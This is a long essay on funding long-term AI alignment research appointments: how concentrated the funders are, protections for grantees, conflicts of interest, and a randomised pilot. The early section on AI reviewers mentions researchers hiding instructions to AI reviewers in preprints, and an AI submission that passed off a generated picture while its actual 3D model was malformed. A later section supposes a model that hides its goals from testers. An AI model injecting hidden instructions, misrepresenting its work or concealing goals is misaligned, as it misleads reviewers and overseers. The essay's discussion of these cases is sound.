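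### AI systems as reviewers

AI systems could make the scores less noisy by doing checks a panel has no time for. They can rerun an investigator's code, go through a proof line by line, and look for earlier work she should have cited. A person can usually confirm what they find.

Models are less reliable at deciding what matters. In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) graded models on tasks such as planning research projects, using the standards Epoch applies to its staff. The leading models averaged 65 percent. In November, Hong found that none of six models met the employee standard, although the best had improved to 82 percent. On research tasks, the models had trouble picking out the key findings, which is a large part of a renewal panel's job. They also preferred their own output to better human work.

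That preference could distort a review. AI will probably have written much of the text and code in any record a panel sees in 2033, and a model might favour the investigator whose papers most resemble its own writing. An investigator could also run her report through the same model and revise it until the score stopped rising. Nikkei reported in 2025 that some researchers had used a cruder trick, hiding instructions to AI reviewers in their preprints.

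Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* describes another attempt to replace human judges, this time for paid digital work such as floor plans and 3D models. An AI judge opens the files as a client would and decides whether the work is acceptable, but the paper concludes that human judges are still necessary. A hasty judge could be misled by one submission, in which GPT-5.5 supplied a good-looking picture of a bathroom that came from an image generator, while its actual 3D model was malformed. An alignment paper can have the same fault if its abstract is impressive but the experiment behind it doesn't work.

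Using AI models to review alignment research also creates a conflict of interest that most fields lack. A company's model might have to review research on how that company's models deceive people, and if the research is right, the review may not be trustworthy. The funder should use models from at least two developers, show the models' reports to the investigator so she can correct errors, and give the models no vote.

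An AI reviewer would be hard to test on old papers, because its training data probably includes later verdicts on them, which it could repeat. To find out whether it can assess unfamiliar work, the funder would have to record its assessments of new papers and compare them, some years later, with how the work turned out.

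## Protecting appointments when a few funders pay for the field

A careful review is of little use to an investigator if the funder closes or changes its mind first. HHMI investigators face little of this risk. HHMI pays them from its endowment, and its founder, Howard Hughes, died in 1976, so no living donor can withdraw the money. An alignment programme would probably depend on living donors, and a single funder accounts for more than half of what the field's main funders expect to give in 2026. Donors can protect investigators, mostly by paying early and giving up control, but both have large drawbacks for the donors.

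### How concentrated the money is

Manifund's bulletin for November 2026 estimates what thirteen AI safety funders gave in 2025 and expect to give in 2026.

| Millions of dollars | 2025 | 2026 (expected) |
|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | 409 | 1,000 |
| OpenAI Foundation | 0 | 250 |
| Longview Philanthropy | 60 | 200 |
| Macroscopic | 30 | 100 |
| Astralis | Not listed | 100 |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | 35 | 64 |
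| Lightcone Commons | 0 | 45 |
| AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund | 15 | 40 |
| Five smaller funders | 17 | 53 |
| **Total** | **566** | **1,852** |
| Coefficient's share | 72% | 54% |
| Herfindahl index | 5,400 | 3,300 |

Economists measure how concentrated a market is with the Herfindahl index, which is the sum of the squares of each participant's percentage share. A field with one funder scores 10,000, and a field with ten equal funders scores 1,000. American competition authorities consider a market highly concentrated if it scores above 1,800. The field's 2025 score is equivalent to having slightly fewer than two funders of equal size, and its 2026 score is equivalent to having three.

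The figures are rough. They count some money twice because Coefficient gave BlueDot $25.6 million over three years and BlueDot makes its own grants. They also include money for other causes. Coefficient's $1 billion for 2026 is for catastrophic risks in general, and Macroscopic, a Swiss nonprofit, also funds animal welfare. For 2025, Coefficient put its commitments to technical AI safety, security and fieldbuilding at $351 million, which lowers its share to 69 percent and the index to about 5,000. If a quarter of its 2026 money went to other risks, its share would be 47 percent and the index about 2,700.

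Funding looks more concentrated when it is counted by donor instead of by organisation. Dustin Moskovitz, who with Cari Tuna provides most of Coefficient's money, is also paying $29 million of the Survival and Flourishing Fund's main round and planned to put about $5 million into Lightcone Commons' first round. Adding those sums to Coefficient's raises its 2026 share to 56 percent and the index to about 3,500.

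Much of the apparent improvement between the two years comes from the OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that owns a large stake in OpenAI. The foundation's $250 million is an estimate, and by the start of November it had not published a list of grants from its AI resilience programme, which includes model safety. Without the foundation, Coefficient's share for 2026 would be 62 percent and the index about 4,200.

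A researcher looking for money has even fewer choices than these numbers suggest. The OpenAI Foundation does not take applications for AI safety work, Astralis does not accept unsolicited requests, and Coefficient finds most of its grants through its own research. The six funders that accept general applications together expect to give about $142 million in 2026, 8 percent of the total. More than three-quarters of that comes from the Survival and Flourishing Fund and Lightcone Commons, which share Moskovitz and Jaan Tallinn as donors.

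### One large funder or several

Jack Lewars, who advises wealthy donors, compares Coefficient's position to a monopsony, a market with many sellers and one buyer, who can push down prices. A dominant funder can influence what people try to do, even without meaning to. Lewars has sat in strategy meetings where organisations asked what Coefficient would think of a plan.

He judges whether a funder is too dominant by asking if anyone else could become a grantee's main supporter should that funder leave. Long appointments do badly on this test because they are expensive. The theorist's group in the earlier budget costs $923,000 a year, nearly a quarter of what the Transformative AI Fund expects to give in 2026. The experimenter's group would take almost two-thirds of that amount.

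Lewars would rather have two funders of Coefficient's size than one twice as large. The second could support people whom the first had misjudged, and a scandal at one would not stop the other's grants. He also doubts that one organisation can handle grants of $100,000 and $100 million equally well, since they need different levels of checking and risk tolerance. Coefficient has said that it can typically direct outside donors to opportunities two to five times as cost-effective as its main backer's marginal AI safety grants. This suggests that even a very large funder leaves good work for others to fund.

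He takes seriously several objections to adding a second funder. Experienced grantmakers are scarce, so a new funder might hire them from the old one and end up with the same opinions. Its first grants would probably be worse. Two organisations also cost more to run than one, and they sometimes fund the same thing by accident. The shortage of people would be especially awkward for appointments, because both funders would want the same few independent reviewers.

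The objection that seems to worry Lewars most is the unilateralist's curse. When any funder can act alone, a harmful project needs to convince only the most optimistic one. If each funder has a 5 percent chance of wrongly approving a particular harmful project, the chance that it gets money rises from 5 percent with one funder to 54 percent with fifteen judging independently. Lewars expects fewer than fifteen large funders, and they could share their assessments, so the real increase would be smaller.

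Having several independent funders also helps good work that most of them dislike. If each of three funders independently has a 30 percent chance of supporting an unusual theorist, she has a 66 percent chance of getting support from at least one. This benefit probably matters more than the curse for most alignment appointments. The exception would be a researcher whose work might make AI systems much more capable. A funder should discuss that appointment with other funders before making it.

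Lewars runs an advisory firm and a small fund, and he acknowledges that this gives him a stake in donors spreading their money around. He still makes a persuasive case that an investigator's security depends on who could replace her funder. But a second funder offers little protection if it shares donors with the first, and an investigator can't create one herself, so she needs terms that still protect her if her funder disappears.

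### How support has ended

FTX, a cryptocurrency exchange, filed for bankruptcy in November 2022. Its charitable arm included the Future Fund, which had committed about $160 million in grants, some of them for AI safety. The fund's staff resigned that month and warned that it would probably be unable to pay many of the grants it had promised. Money already paid out was also at risk, and Effective Ventures, a charity that ran several projects connected with effective altruism, later agreed to return about $27 million to the bankruptcy estate.

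The Long-Term Future Fund closed in August 2026 because its managers wanted to do other things. In *Closing the LTFF*, one of them explains that the grants they found most exciting, such as those to individuals and for-profit companies, also created the most legal risk for the Centre for Effective Altruism, the charity that housed the fund. This manager gradually began to factor in the charity's difficulties when deciding which grants to consider. The managers closed the fund instead of handing over its name because they thought donors had trusted particular people's judgement.

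This was considerate towards the donors, and the managers also tried to look after applicants. They set aside about three-quarters of the remaining money for distribution under their own oversight, and transferred most applications to Lightcone Commons where they had permission. But a researcher halfway through a seven-year appointment would have needed someone to take over the promise. By Manifund's account, the fund had about $3.7 million left, enough to pay for the theorist's group for four years if nobody else received anything. Its annual giving had also fallen, from between $5 million and $6 million through 2024 to $1.2 million in 2025.

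The Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) published its 2026 grant recommendations on 30 September and on 3 October withdrew the one for John Wentworth, whose work on the theory of agency is described above. In a notice quoted by Manifund, SFF said it had learned of public statements by Wentworth that it found "objectionable, disturbing, and contrary to the values of SFF". The donors would not pay the rest of the recommended money, although SFF had already paid an earlier grant. Manifund does not identify the statements or report a reply from Wentworth.

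The stated reason was his public statements, not his research. A donor can reasonably refuse to support someone whose statements it finds abhorrent, but it is also reasonable for a researcher to want to know beforehand which statements the donor won't accept. The disagreement is much more serious in a long appointment, because the researcher may have relied on it when turning down a permanent job and hiring students.

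### Six safeguards and their costs

The table shows how far six safeguards would protect an investigator in situations like these.

| Safeguard | Donor goes bankrupt | Managers close the fund | Donor objects to public statements | Main cost to the donor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full term paid in advance | Partly | Yes | Only if the donor can't reclaim the money | Lower returns and less flexibility |
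| Separate reserve for the phase-out | For two years | For two years | For two years, if it covers dismissals | Idle money |
| Several donors, none above a set share | Mostly | No | Not if they all object | Slower fundraising and shared control |
| Board that donors can't dismiss | No | Partly | Yes, if the board holds the money and disagrees | Loss of control |
| Written grounds for ending an appointment | No | No | She knows the limits in advance | May have to pay someone it dislikes |
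| Protection for critics | No | No | If the statements are criticism it covers | May have to pay for attacks on itself |

None of these protections covers every risk. The Long-Term Future Fund had many donors, but that did not help when its managers left. SFF's main round had two donors, and both withdrew from the grant to Wentworth.

### Paying early

The strongest protection is for the funder to pay for the whole term at the start. The funder makes an irrevocable gift to the host institution or an independent charity, which keeps the money in a restricted account and pays the investigator's costs each year. Later changes in the funder's staff or strategy then don't affect her appointment.

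This costs the donor less than it might seem, because the account earns interest. Suppose the theorist's group needs $923,000 at the start of each year, with no inflation. If the account holds safe bonds paying 4 percent, a deposit of $5.76 million will cover all seven years. If the donor instead kept the money and earned 8 percent on riskier investments, $5.19 million would be enough. The protection therefore costs about $570,000, or 9 percent of the $6.46 million the group receives over the seven years.

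The loss of flexibility may matter more to the donor. A donor that decides after two years that its money would do more good elsewhere can't get it back. A clause that reopens the appointment when AI systems take over most alignment research would partly solve this problem. The contract should send any money released by the clause to other alignment research, not back to the donor, so that the donor has no financial reason to want the clause triggered.

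A donor that can't accept this could use a version of the rolling term, paying for three years at the start and one more on each anniversary until it has covered all seven. This would initially tie up about $2.8 million. As with any rolling term, the yearly payment should be automatic.

Advance payment works less well for the experimenter, because about half of her budget is for computing, and that amount has to be set every year. A donor that set it could punish her by cutting it to the contract's minimum. The account's managers have nothing to gain from a cut, so they, rather than the donor, should set the amount above the minimum.

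Early payment also doesn't fully protect a programme if a donor goes bankrupt. American bankruptcy law lets a trustee recover some gifts made in the two years before the bankruptcy, and state laws often cover older gifts. A programme should find out where the money for a large gift came from and be cautious about relying on a donor whose wealth is new and hard to verify.

A reserve for the phase-out is cheaper than paying for the full term in advance. The theorist's reserve would need about $1.8 million, which would cost the donor roughly $70,000 a year at the same difference in returns. A separate charity or a restricted account should hold the money, because a closing fund may otherwise spend it on existing obligations. Unlike full payment, the reserve doesn't free her to start five years of slow work.

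### Several donors

A programme could decide that no donor may provide more than, say, 40 percent of its money. The programme would then be less likely to lose all its funding but more likely to lose some of it. Suppose each donor has a 10 percent chance of leaving in any year. A single donor then has a 52 percent chance of leaving within seven years. With three donors who decide independently, the chance that all of them leave in that time is 14 percent, but the chance that at least one does is 89 percent.

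Several donors are therefore most useful when they agree in advance to cover for each other. Each of the three could promise to raise its contribution by up to half if another left, which would be just enough to replace the lost third of the funding. Each donor would have to be able to afford the increase, though it may never have to pay it. Without such an agreement, the programme needs a reserve to fill the gap while it looks for a new donor.

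The cap also has to apply to people, not only organisations. A programme might get 40 percent of its money from Coefficient and 30 percent each from SFF and Lightcone Commons, and appear to respect the cap. But if SFF and Lightcone Commons pass on Moskovitz's money in the proportions of their recent rounds, counting his planned $5 million for Lightcone Commons, he and Tuna would be the source of about 57 percent of the programme's income. The programme would lose that money if they left the field.

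Under a 40 percent cap, a donor with $10 million to give must wait until others have contributed $15 million. Tallinn accepted a milder condition for the first round of Lightcone Commons, offering $10 million if other funders matched it. Such conditions can attract money that would not otherwise have come, but good candidates may have to wait a year if other funders hold back. A new programme could let its first donor exceed the cap for two or three years while it looks for more donors.

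### Who can end an appointment, and why

A board that donors can't dismiss protects appointments only if it already has the money, because donors who pay in yearly instalments can stop paying. If the board holds the money, its members should serve fixed terms, and an outside body should choose at least some of their successors, as with the review panel's chair.

If the donor decides that the board is wasting the money, it can complain and refuse to give more, but it can't recover what it has given. The board could also become complacent, since nobody can remove it. A programme that has to raise new money every seven years or so would guard against this better than one with a permanent endowment, because donors could judge the board's record before paying for more appointments.

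SFF does the opposite and keeps power with the donors. *SFF is very suboptimal* counts this as a success because the giving stays responsive to the donors' views. But it also reports that the donors settle the total budget only at the end, so even the recommenders have little idea how much each applicant will get, and that nobody is responsible for following a grantee from one year to the next. These conditions are tolerable for a one-year project grant but would make a seven-year promise impossible.

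With written grounds for termination, both sides would know what can end an appointment. The Sigrid Rausing Trust's *Statement* describes how one private foundation applied such terms to its grantees' speech. The trust's grant agreements prohibit grantees from promoting violence or using inflammatory or discriminatory language, and allow it to suspend or cancel grants if they do. After the Hamas attacks of 7 October 2023 and the bombardment of Gaza that followed, the trust reviewed the websites and social media of all its grantees. It concluded that a small number had broken the terms, and cancelled grants. The grantees could read the rule in advance, but a word like "inflammatory" still leaves much to the funder's judgement.

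The National Lottery Community Fund, a public funder that distributes British lottery money, has a more gradual procedure. Its *Why we might consider withdrawing a grant* explains that it suspends payments when it believes a grantee has broken the terms. If the breach is serious and the grantee can't put it right, the fund may withdraw the unpaid money, recover what it has already paid, or both. The fund's *Withdrawing a grant* adds that a grantee who disagrees can request a review of the decision.

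An appointment could use a similar sequence with a short list of grounds, such as fabricating results, misusing money, abandoning research or advocating violence. A suspended investigator should keep receiving her salary until someone independent of the donor has decided the case. The funder should be able to recover past payments only for fraud, because a broader right would undo the benefit of paying in advance. If the investigator loses the appointment, her staff should still get the phase-out, since a doctoral student has no control over what her supervisor posts online.

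The donor may have to support someone it has come to dislike. If the theorist says something appalling but permitted at the end of her second year, the donor must still pay $4.6 million for the remaining five years. The contract could let the donor remove its name from the appointment and criticise her publicly. This gives the donor most of what it needs to protect its reputation, though some donors would not think it enough.

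A funder's unwritten limits can do as much damage as the terms of its contract. A commenter in *lukeprog's quick takes*, a discussion on the Effective Altruism Forum, suspected that Good Ventures, Coefficient's main backer, would not fund right-of-centre policy work. The commenter did not object to such a choice, but argued that a funder this important to a field should be open about which subjects it won't support, so that other donors and people planning careers can adjust. For an appointments programme, this openness has few drawbacks beyond some unpleasant publicity. The programme should also not exclude more subjects for researchers it has already appointed.

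### Critics of funders and AI companies

Alignment researchers sometimes have to say unwelcome things about the companies whose systems they study. *The MisAnthropic Statement*, published in light of Anthropic's public offering, accuses the company of using its reputation for safety to win over investors and the public while racing to build self-improving AI. Its signatories include Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, and Geoffrey Irving, chief scientist of Resolution, to which Coefficient gave $160 million in 2026.

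Irving's signature shows that receiving a very large grant does not keep everyone quiet. But he and Soares are well known and lead established organisations, and their target was a company, not the funder. A researcher with a year of funding left and a family to support would think harder before signing, especially if she expected her next donor to be an Anthropic employee.

The contract should therefore state that criticism of the funder, its donors or any AI company is never a reason to end or reduce an appointment. It should cover reductions because a donor could otherwise keep paying the salary but cut the computing budget. Donors should also have no right to see papers before publication, except to check for information that could help people misuse AI systems. Someone without a financial interest could do that check instead.

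Cases are hard when people disagree about what counts as criticism. SFF's organisers, for example, object to work that inflames public debate, but one person might call an angry open letter inflammatory and another might call it a fair warning. The independent person who decides other disputes should decide these too, and the funder should have to show that the investigator went beyond criticism.

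This clause can't stop a donor from declining to fund anyone's next term after an investigator offends it, or from privately telling other donors that she is difficult. The donor takes a more obvious risk, since it may end up funding an effective campaign against its own views. A donor that wants independent research has to accept that possibility.

### Money from AI companies and their staff

Donors with a stake in an AI company have a conflict of interest. Suppose a donor owns $500 million of shares and an investigator finds that the company's newest model hides its goals from testers. If the finding lowers the share price by 1 percent, the donor loses $5 million, most of what the theorist's appointment costs. Even if the donor would never interfere, the investigator may foresee this loss and choose a subject less likely to upset the donor.

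Money from AI companies and their staff could soon be hard to avoid. The OpenAI Foundation accounts for about 13 percent of the giving expected in 2026. Lewars thinks that new AI wealth could bring more than $37 billion into philanthropy, and *Closing the LTFF* describes other funders' interest in how to spend billions of dollars from company employees. A programme could refuse this money, as Astralis does, but it would lose many of the donors who understand the subject best and might appoint fewer people as a result.

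A gift from the company deserves the most suspicion, because the company may also control the investigator's access to its models and could threaten to withdraw both the money and the access. An employee giving her own money has less power, but she still owns shares and has to face her colleagues. A former employee who has sold her shares is much closer to an ordinary donor, though she may still have friends at the company.

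A programme that accepts such money should take it in advance and sell any donated shares as soon as it can. If it keeps them, a finding that hurts the company will also reduce the investigator's funding. Donors lose little from an early sale except the chance for their gift to grow, though restrictions may delay the sale. Donors should have no part in choosing or renewing investigators, and the programme should publish their names and ties to the company.

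The 40 percent limit should also apply to the combined donations of everyone whose wealth comes from the same AI company. Twenty Anthropic employees may have different opinions about alignment, but their shares will fall on the same day, and a programme like this ought to protect the research most likely to cause that fall. The drawback is that the programme may have to turn away a willing donor because her colleagues gave first.

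## Designing and testing a pilot programme

No alignment funder has yet offered appointments with all these protections, so it makes sense to start with a pilot that one donor could afford and others could learn from. The illustrative programme below has twelve investigators, each with a five-year term and $1 million a year.

### An illustrative programme

The term costs $60 million. If the funder declines to renew a fifth of the investigators (2.4 people on average), their two-year phase-outs add $4.8 million. If the funder leaves, all twelve investigators need a phase-out, which adds $24 million instead. The funder should deposit $84 million at the start to cover the term and the larger phase-out cost, ignoring interest and inflation.

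If the funder stays, $19.2 million of the reserve will be left after the first phase-outs. The funder will need all of it for the eventual phase-outs of the 9.6 people it renews, so their second term would require another $48 million.

A budget of $1 million a year covers the theorist's group described earlier, but less than half of the experimenter's. Even if the other eleven investigators were all theorists, only about $1.85 million a year would be left for one experimenter. The pilot therefore suits theorists, and experimenters who can get most of their computing elsewhere.

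The funder could instead spend the same $60 million on seven-year terms at about $714,000 a year. NIH made a similar trade in 2015 with its Maximizing Investigators' Research Award, which gave researchers about 30 percent more time but 10 to 20 percent less money in total. According to *Money, Time, and Grant Design* (2023), some researchers were happy with this, while others feared they would have to lay people off. A theorist working almost alone might prefer the longer term. For a pilot, five years has the advantage of an earlier first review.

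### What else the money could buy

The field's largest funder could easily afford this pilot. Coefficient Giving's *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026) reports $168 million in commitments to technical AI safety, security and fieldbuilding in 2024 and projects more than $1 billion in 2026. The pilot's $12 million a year is about 1.2 percent of the 2026 figure. In August 2026 alone, Coefficient committed $352 million, nearly six times the pilot's five-year cost of $60 million.

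Coefficient is shorter on staff time than on money, and choosing twelve people carefully takes far more work than giving the same amount of money to one organisation. An outside panel could do most of that work, but someone would still have to set it up.

Project grants would reach many more people. The Alignment Project awarded more than £27 million to over 60 projects in its first round, an average of about $600,000 each. At that price, $60 million would pay for about 100 projects. The 41 proposals that the Alignment Project shortlisted but did not fund would have cost about $25 million. Good small projects also go unfunded. Manifund reports that grantmaking.ai, a new scheme it hosts, gave $1 million to 33 projects, although reviewers had endorsed 91.

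The strongest argument for project grants is that nobody knows which research will work, so a funder should try many things. Some evidence from biomedicine supports spreading money widely. Nintil's *Fund people, not projects IV* cites a 2018 analysis by Wahls, which found that total citations per dollar were highest when each investigator received about $400,000 a year. The pilot's budget would support 30 people at that level. *Is Research Funding Always Beneficial?* (2022) cites evidence that smaller grants seem to help productivity more than larger grants for research centres.

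But this argument assumes that there are capable researchers without funding. The NIH has many such people. *The NIH must reduce disparities in funding to maximize its return* estimates that about 60,000 applicants received no project funding over a five-year period. Alignment also has many applicants, but few experienced researchers. Total citations can also miss breakthroughs, as in the Pioneer evaluation.

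The other alternative is to fund a single research organisation. The Roots of Progress, a blog about scientific and technological progress, argues for giving block funding to an organisation with hundreds of scientists, as Bell Labs had. In alignment, the nearest example is Resolution, a new nonprofit that combines theory with experiments. Resolution's *Announcing our $160M grant from Coefficient Giving* describes a base of $108 million, plus $52 million that depends on hiring and computing needs. The grant took six weeks from first conversation to confirmation.

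The best argument for this approach is speed. Resolution argues that if superintelligence arrives in a few years, separate organisations that share ideas only every six months will have very few chances to build on each other's work. A large organisation can also share engineers across research groups and afford the security that AI companies may demand before giving outsiders access to unreleased models. At the rates in the earlier budgets, the pilot's $12 million a year would pay for between 23 and 39 people, whether they worked at one site or twelve.

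Resolution's founders acknowledge that they may take experienced researchers whom other new organisations need, and that they don't plan to recruit people who still need a lot of mentoring. They also worry that their researchers could converge on the same few ideas, as they think has happened at the AI companies. To prevent this, they plan to give research directors substantial freedom over their subjects and hiring. Investigators have similar freedom, except that they have no scientific boss, while the directors report to Geoffrey Irving.

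A donor who expects superhuman AI within three years should probably choose the organisation. For a donor who expects it later, the pilot looks better, especially for researchers whose ideas don't fit any organisation's plans. The pilot should be compared with what another $60 million would add to project grants or to Resolution, rather than with the average project grant or Resolution's first $160 million, because other funders already pay for those.

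### From the call to the first review

In HHMI's 2024 competition, the earliest start date was 1 September 2024, more than 17 months after the application deadline of 21 March 2023, according to Caltech. A pilot with perhaps 60 serious applicants could complete the process in about six months.

| Date | Step | Who decides |
|---|---|---|
| January–March 2027 | Deposit the money; publish the rules and evaluation plan | Donor, then the board |
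| April–June 2027 | Invite applications and approach promising people | Staff, on eligibility only |
| July–August 2027 | Read some work by every applicant and keep about 30 | Pairs of reviewers |
| September–November 2027 | Read further, interview and score | Panels of seven |
| December 2027 | Draw lots among near-equal finalists | Independent evaluator |
| January 2028 | Start the appointments | Board and host institutions |
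| December 2029 | Choose the standard for the first review | Each investigator |
| April 2032 | Review the investigators' work | Panel, with a second panel for anyone it would drop |
| June 2032 | Decide on renewals | Board |
| January 2033 | Start second terms or phase-outs | – |

The autumn of 2027 would be the busiest time for reviewers. If each of the 30 finalists received the review suggested for renewals, with seven people spending six days each, every reviewer in a pool of 20 would have to work 63 days. Allowing two days per finalist instead would reduce this to 21 days and cost about $630,000. The twelve renewal reviews would cost about $760,000.

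At the end, the board can overrule a panel only on grounds it published before the call. The donor makes no decisions after the first quarter of 2027.

### Comparing winners and losers of the draw

Using a lottery to choose between closely matched finalists also allows an experiment. If the panels find 24 finalists they can't meaningfully rank, the evaluator can randomly select 12 for appointments and follow the other 12 for comparison. Any later difference between the groups must then come from the appointments or chance.

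New Zealand's Health Research Council has funded shortlisted applicants at random since 2013. *The impact of winning funding on researcher productivity* (Barnett, Blakely and colleagues, 2024) followed 88 of them for an average of 3.8 years. Those who won funding published about 5 percent less and received about 6 percent more citations than those who didn't, but both differences could easily be due to chance.

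Before the draw, the pilot's designers should decide what to measure, as *Where next for partial randomisation of research funding?* (Stafford, Rombach and colleagues, 2023) recommends for any such trial. The evaluator could interview all 24 people every year, asking the same questions about changes of direction and abandoned lines of work. The evaluator should also count the groups from rival schools that have used each person's results, and the trainees who are still doing alignment research two years after leaving. Finally, the evaluator should record whether the researchers themselves have left for AI companies.

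Some of these measures are hard to interpret. A researcher may change direction to follow a fashion, and investigators will train more people because they can afford to hire them. Someone who moves to a company may do more good there. The plan should therefore name one main outcome, probably whether researchers from rival schools of thought use the work. People who don't know which applicants won the draw should check it. If the evaluator instead tested five independent outcomes at the usual 5 percent level, there would be a 23 percent chance of finding at least one difference by luck.

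Some unsuccessful finalists will get money elsewhere, and some investigators will leave early. The evaluator should still count everyone in their original group. The result will then show what the appointment adds to what the finalists would have done without it, which is what a donor needs to know.

The pilot won't separate the effect of freedom from the effect of money, and the HHMI study has the same weakness. To separate them, the funder would have to give the twelve candidates who were not appointed $5 million each for projects they had described in advance. That would double the cost of the term to $120 million.

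The evaluation also has to continue after the first term. The British Academy's *Partial randomisation trial extended small research grants* explains that three years was too short to judge grants lasting up to two years, so the trial will now run until 2028. The pilot's evaluator could report in 2033 and again in 2036, although AI may have transformed the field by then.

Stafford and colleagues suggest that a trial could cost as little as £1 million to run, excluding the grants. UKRI has £49 million for research on science funding and related work from 2026 to 2030, so it might pay for an evaluation. But Coefficient Giving jointly funds UKRI's *Metascience research grants*, so if it also paid for the pilot, the evaluator would need a different source of money. UKRI is already supporting a study by Ohid Yaqub at the University of Sussex that compares funding people with funding projects (UKRI,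 *Metascience Unit research grants successful applicants*, 2025).

### What twelve against twelve can detect

Even a well-run pilot would miss most plausible effects. With twelve people in each group, it would have an 80 percent chance of detecting an effect only if that effect were about 1.2 standard deviations or larger, which means the average investigator would have to do better than about 88 percent of the comparison group. Stafford and colleagues describe an effect of 0.4 standard deviations as moderate.

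Effects on yes-or-no outcomes are no easier to detect. If one of the twelve investigators left for a company, at least seven of the twelve losers would have to leave for the difference to be statistically significant. The New Zealand trial was much larger, but its results were compatible with anything from a 33 percent fall in publications to a 39 percent rise. A trial of that size could easily miss an increase as large as the 39 percent that Azoulay and colleagues estimated for HHMI.

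The pilot may have fewer than twelve researchers in each group, because 60 applicants are unlikely to include 24 equally good finalists and the panels may have clear favourites. If the panels appoint four people outright and draw lots for eight places among sixteen others, the smallest effect the trial can reliably detect rises to about 1.5 standard deviations. The funder should accept this loss of sensitivity, because it would be foolish to reject an outstanding candidate to improve an experiment.

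Several funders could run the same kind of draw and combine their results.

| Programmes combined | People in each group | Smallest effect with an 80% chance of detection | Cost of the first terms |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12 | 1.20 standard deviations | $60 million |
| 2 | 24 | 0.83 | $120 million |
| 4 | 48 | 0.58 | $240 million |
| 11 | 132 | 0.35 | $660 million |

The last row matches the number of awards that Stafford and colleagues calculate for a 90 percent chance of detecting an effect of 0.4. A trial of that size would need 264 near-equal finalists, more than twice the 120 senior researchers assumed earlier for the whole field. Even four programmes would need 96 finalists. The programmes would have to hold their competitions over many years, or include early-career researchers and neighbouring subjects such as computer security.

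Two or three programmes seem more realistic. They would detect smaller effects and show whether the results depend on one funder's panel. Each programme should hold its own draw and compare its winners and losers before anyone combines the figures. The funders would also have to agree on similar terms and the same main outcome, which may be difficult. In a published review of the paper by Stafford and colleagues, Merle Jacob notes that real cases with several funders are rare and that differences in authority and jurisdiction complicate them.

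A single programme can detect slightly smaller effects by measuring people before the draw. If researchers' earlier scores on the main outcome correlate at 0.7 with their later scores, adjusting for the earlier scores lowers the smallest detectable effect from 1.2 to about 0.9 standard deviations. Stafford and colleagues also discuss qualitative comparative analysis, which looks for conditions that are necessary or sufficient for an outcome in samples of 8 to 200. With 24 people, it might suggest, for example, that investigators change direction only when they also have a secure university post. Such a pattern could easily be a coincidence, so it would be a hypothesis to test in the next programme.

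The donor should decide in advance how to treat a result that shows no clear difference, because that is the most likely result even if the appointments help. That result would be a poor reason to close the programme. Interviews and cost data may be more useful, since they can show whether investigators used their freedom and whether good candidates wanted the job.

### Early signs of failure

Some problems should be visible long before the first review.

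| Sign | When to worry | Response |
|---|---|---|
| Investigators chase other grants | They need the money to keep their existing staff | Raise budgets and appoint fewer people next time |
| Investigators choose safe topics | Nobody has changed direction or abandoned anything after three years | Ask them in confidence what they fear, then clarify the review rules |
| The panel never refuses renewal | No refusals in two rounds of twelve | Have new reviewers reread the weakest records |
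| Candidates turn down offers | More than three of the first twelve refuse | Ask why, and reconsider pay, hosts and access to models |
| Investigators leave for companies | Three leave within two years | Interview them and fix whatever they could not get |
| The programme drains small nonprofits | Several investigators come from groups that can't replace them | Delay start dates and help pay for successors |

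HHMI investigators apply for other grants too, so doing so is not in itself a bad sign. The evaluator should ask how much time applications take and what would happen if they failed. A rejection matters more to an investigator who needs the grant to pay her postdoc than to one who wants extra equipment for a side project.

It is a clearer warning if the investigators all stay with safe topics. A third of the Pioneer winners who answered questions about their work had changed direction. If each of the twelve investigators were as likely to do so, the chance that none of them would is less than 1 percent. If none does, they might have chosen well at the start, but more likely they do not believe the funder's promises. The chair could publish examples of failed projects that would count in an investigator's favour.

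Renewing all twelve would be much weaker evidence of a problem. If each investigator has a 12 percent chance of refusal, about the rate recommended earlier for a moderately reliable panel, the panel will renew everyone 22 percent of the time. After 24 reviews, the chance of no refusals falls to about 5 percent. The new reviewers should not know that the first panel renewed these people. The funder should not set a refusal quota, because that would force the panel to drop someone even in a good year.

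If several of these signs appear together, the funder should postpone the second group of appointments but keep its promises to the first. Ending the first group's terms early would ruin the experiment and give future candidates good reason to distrust a five-year offer.
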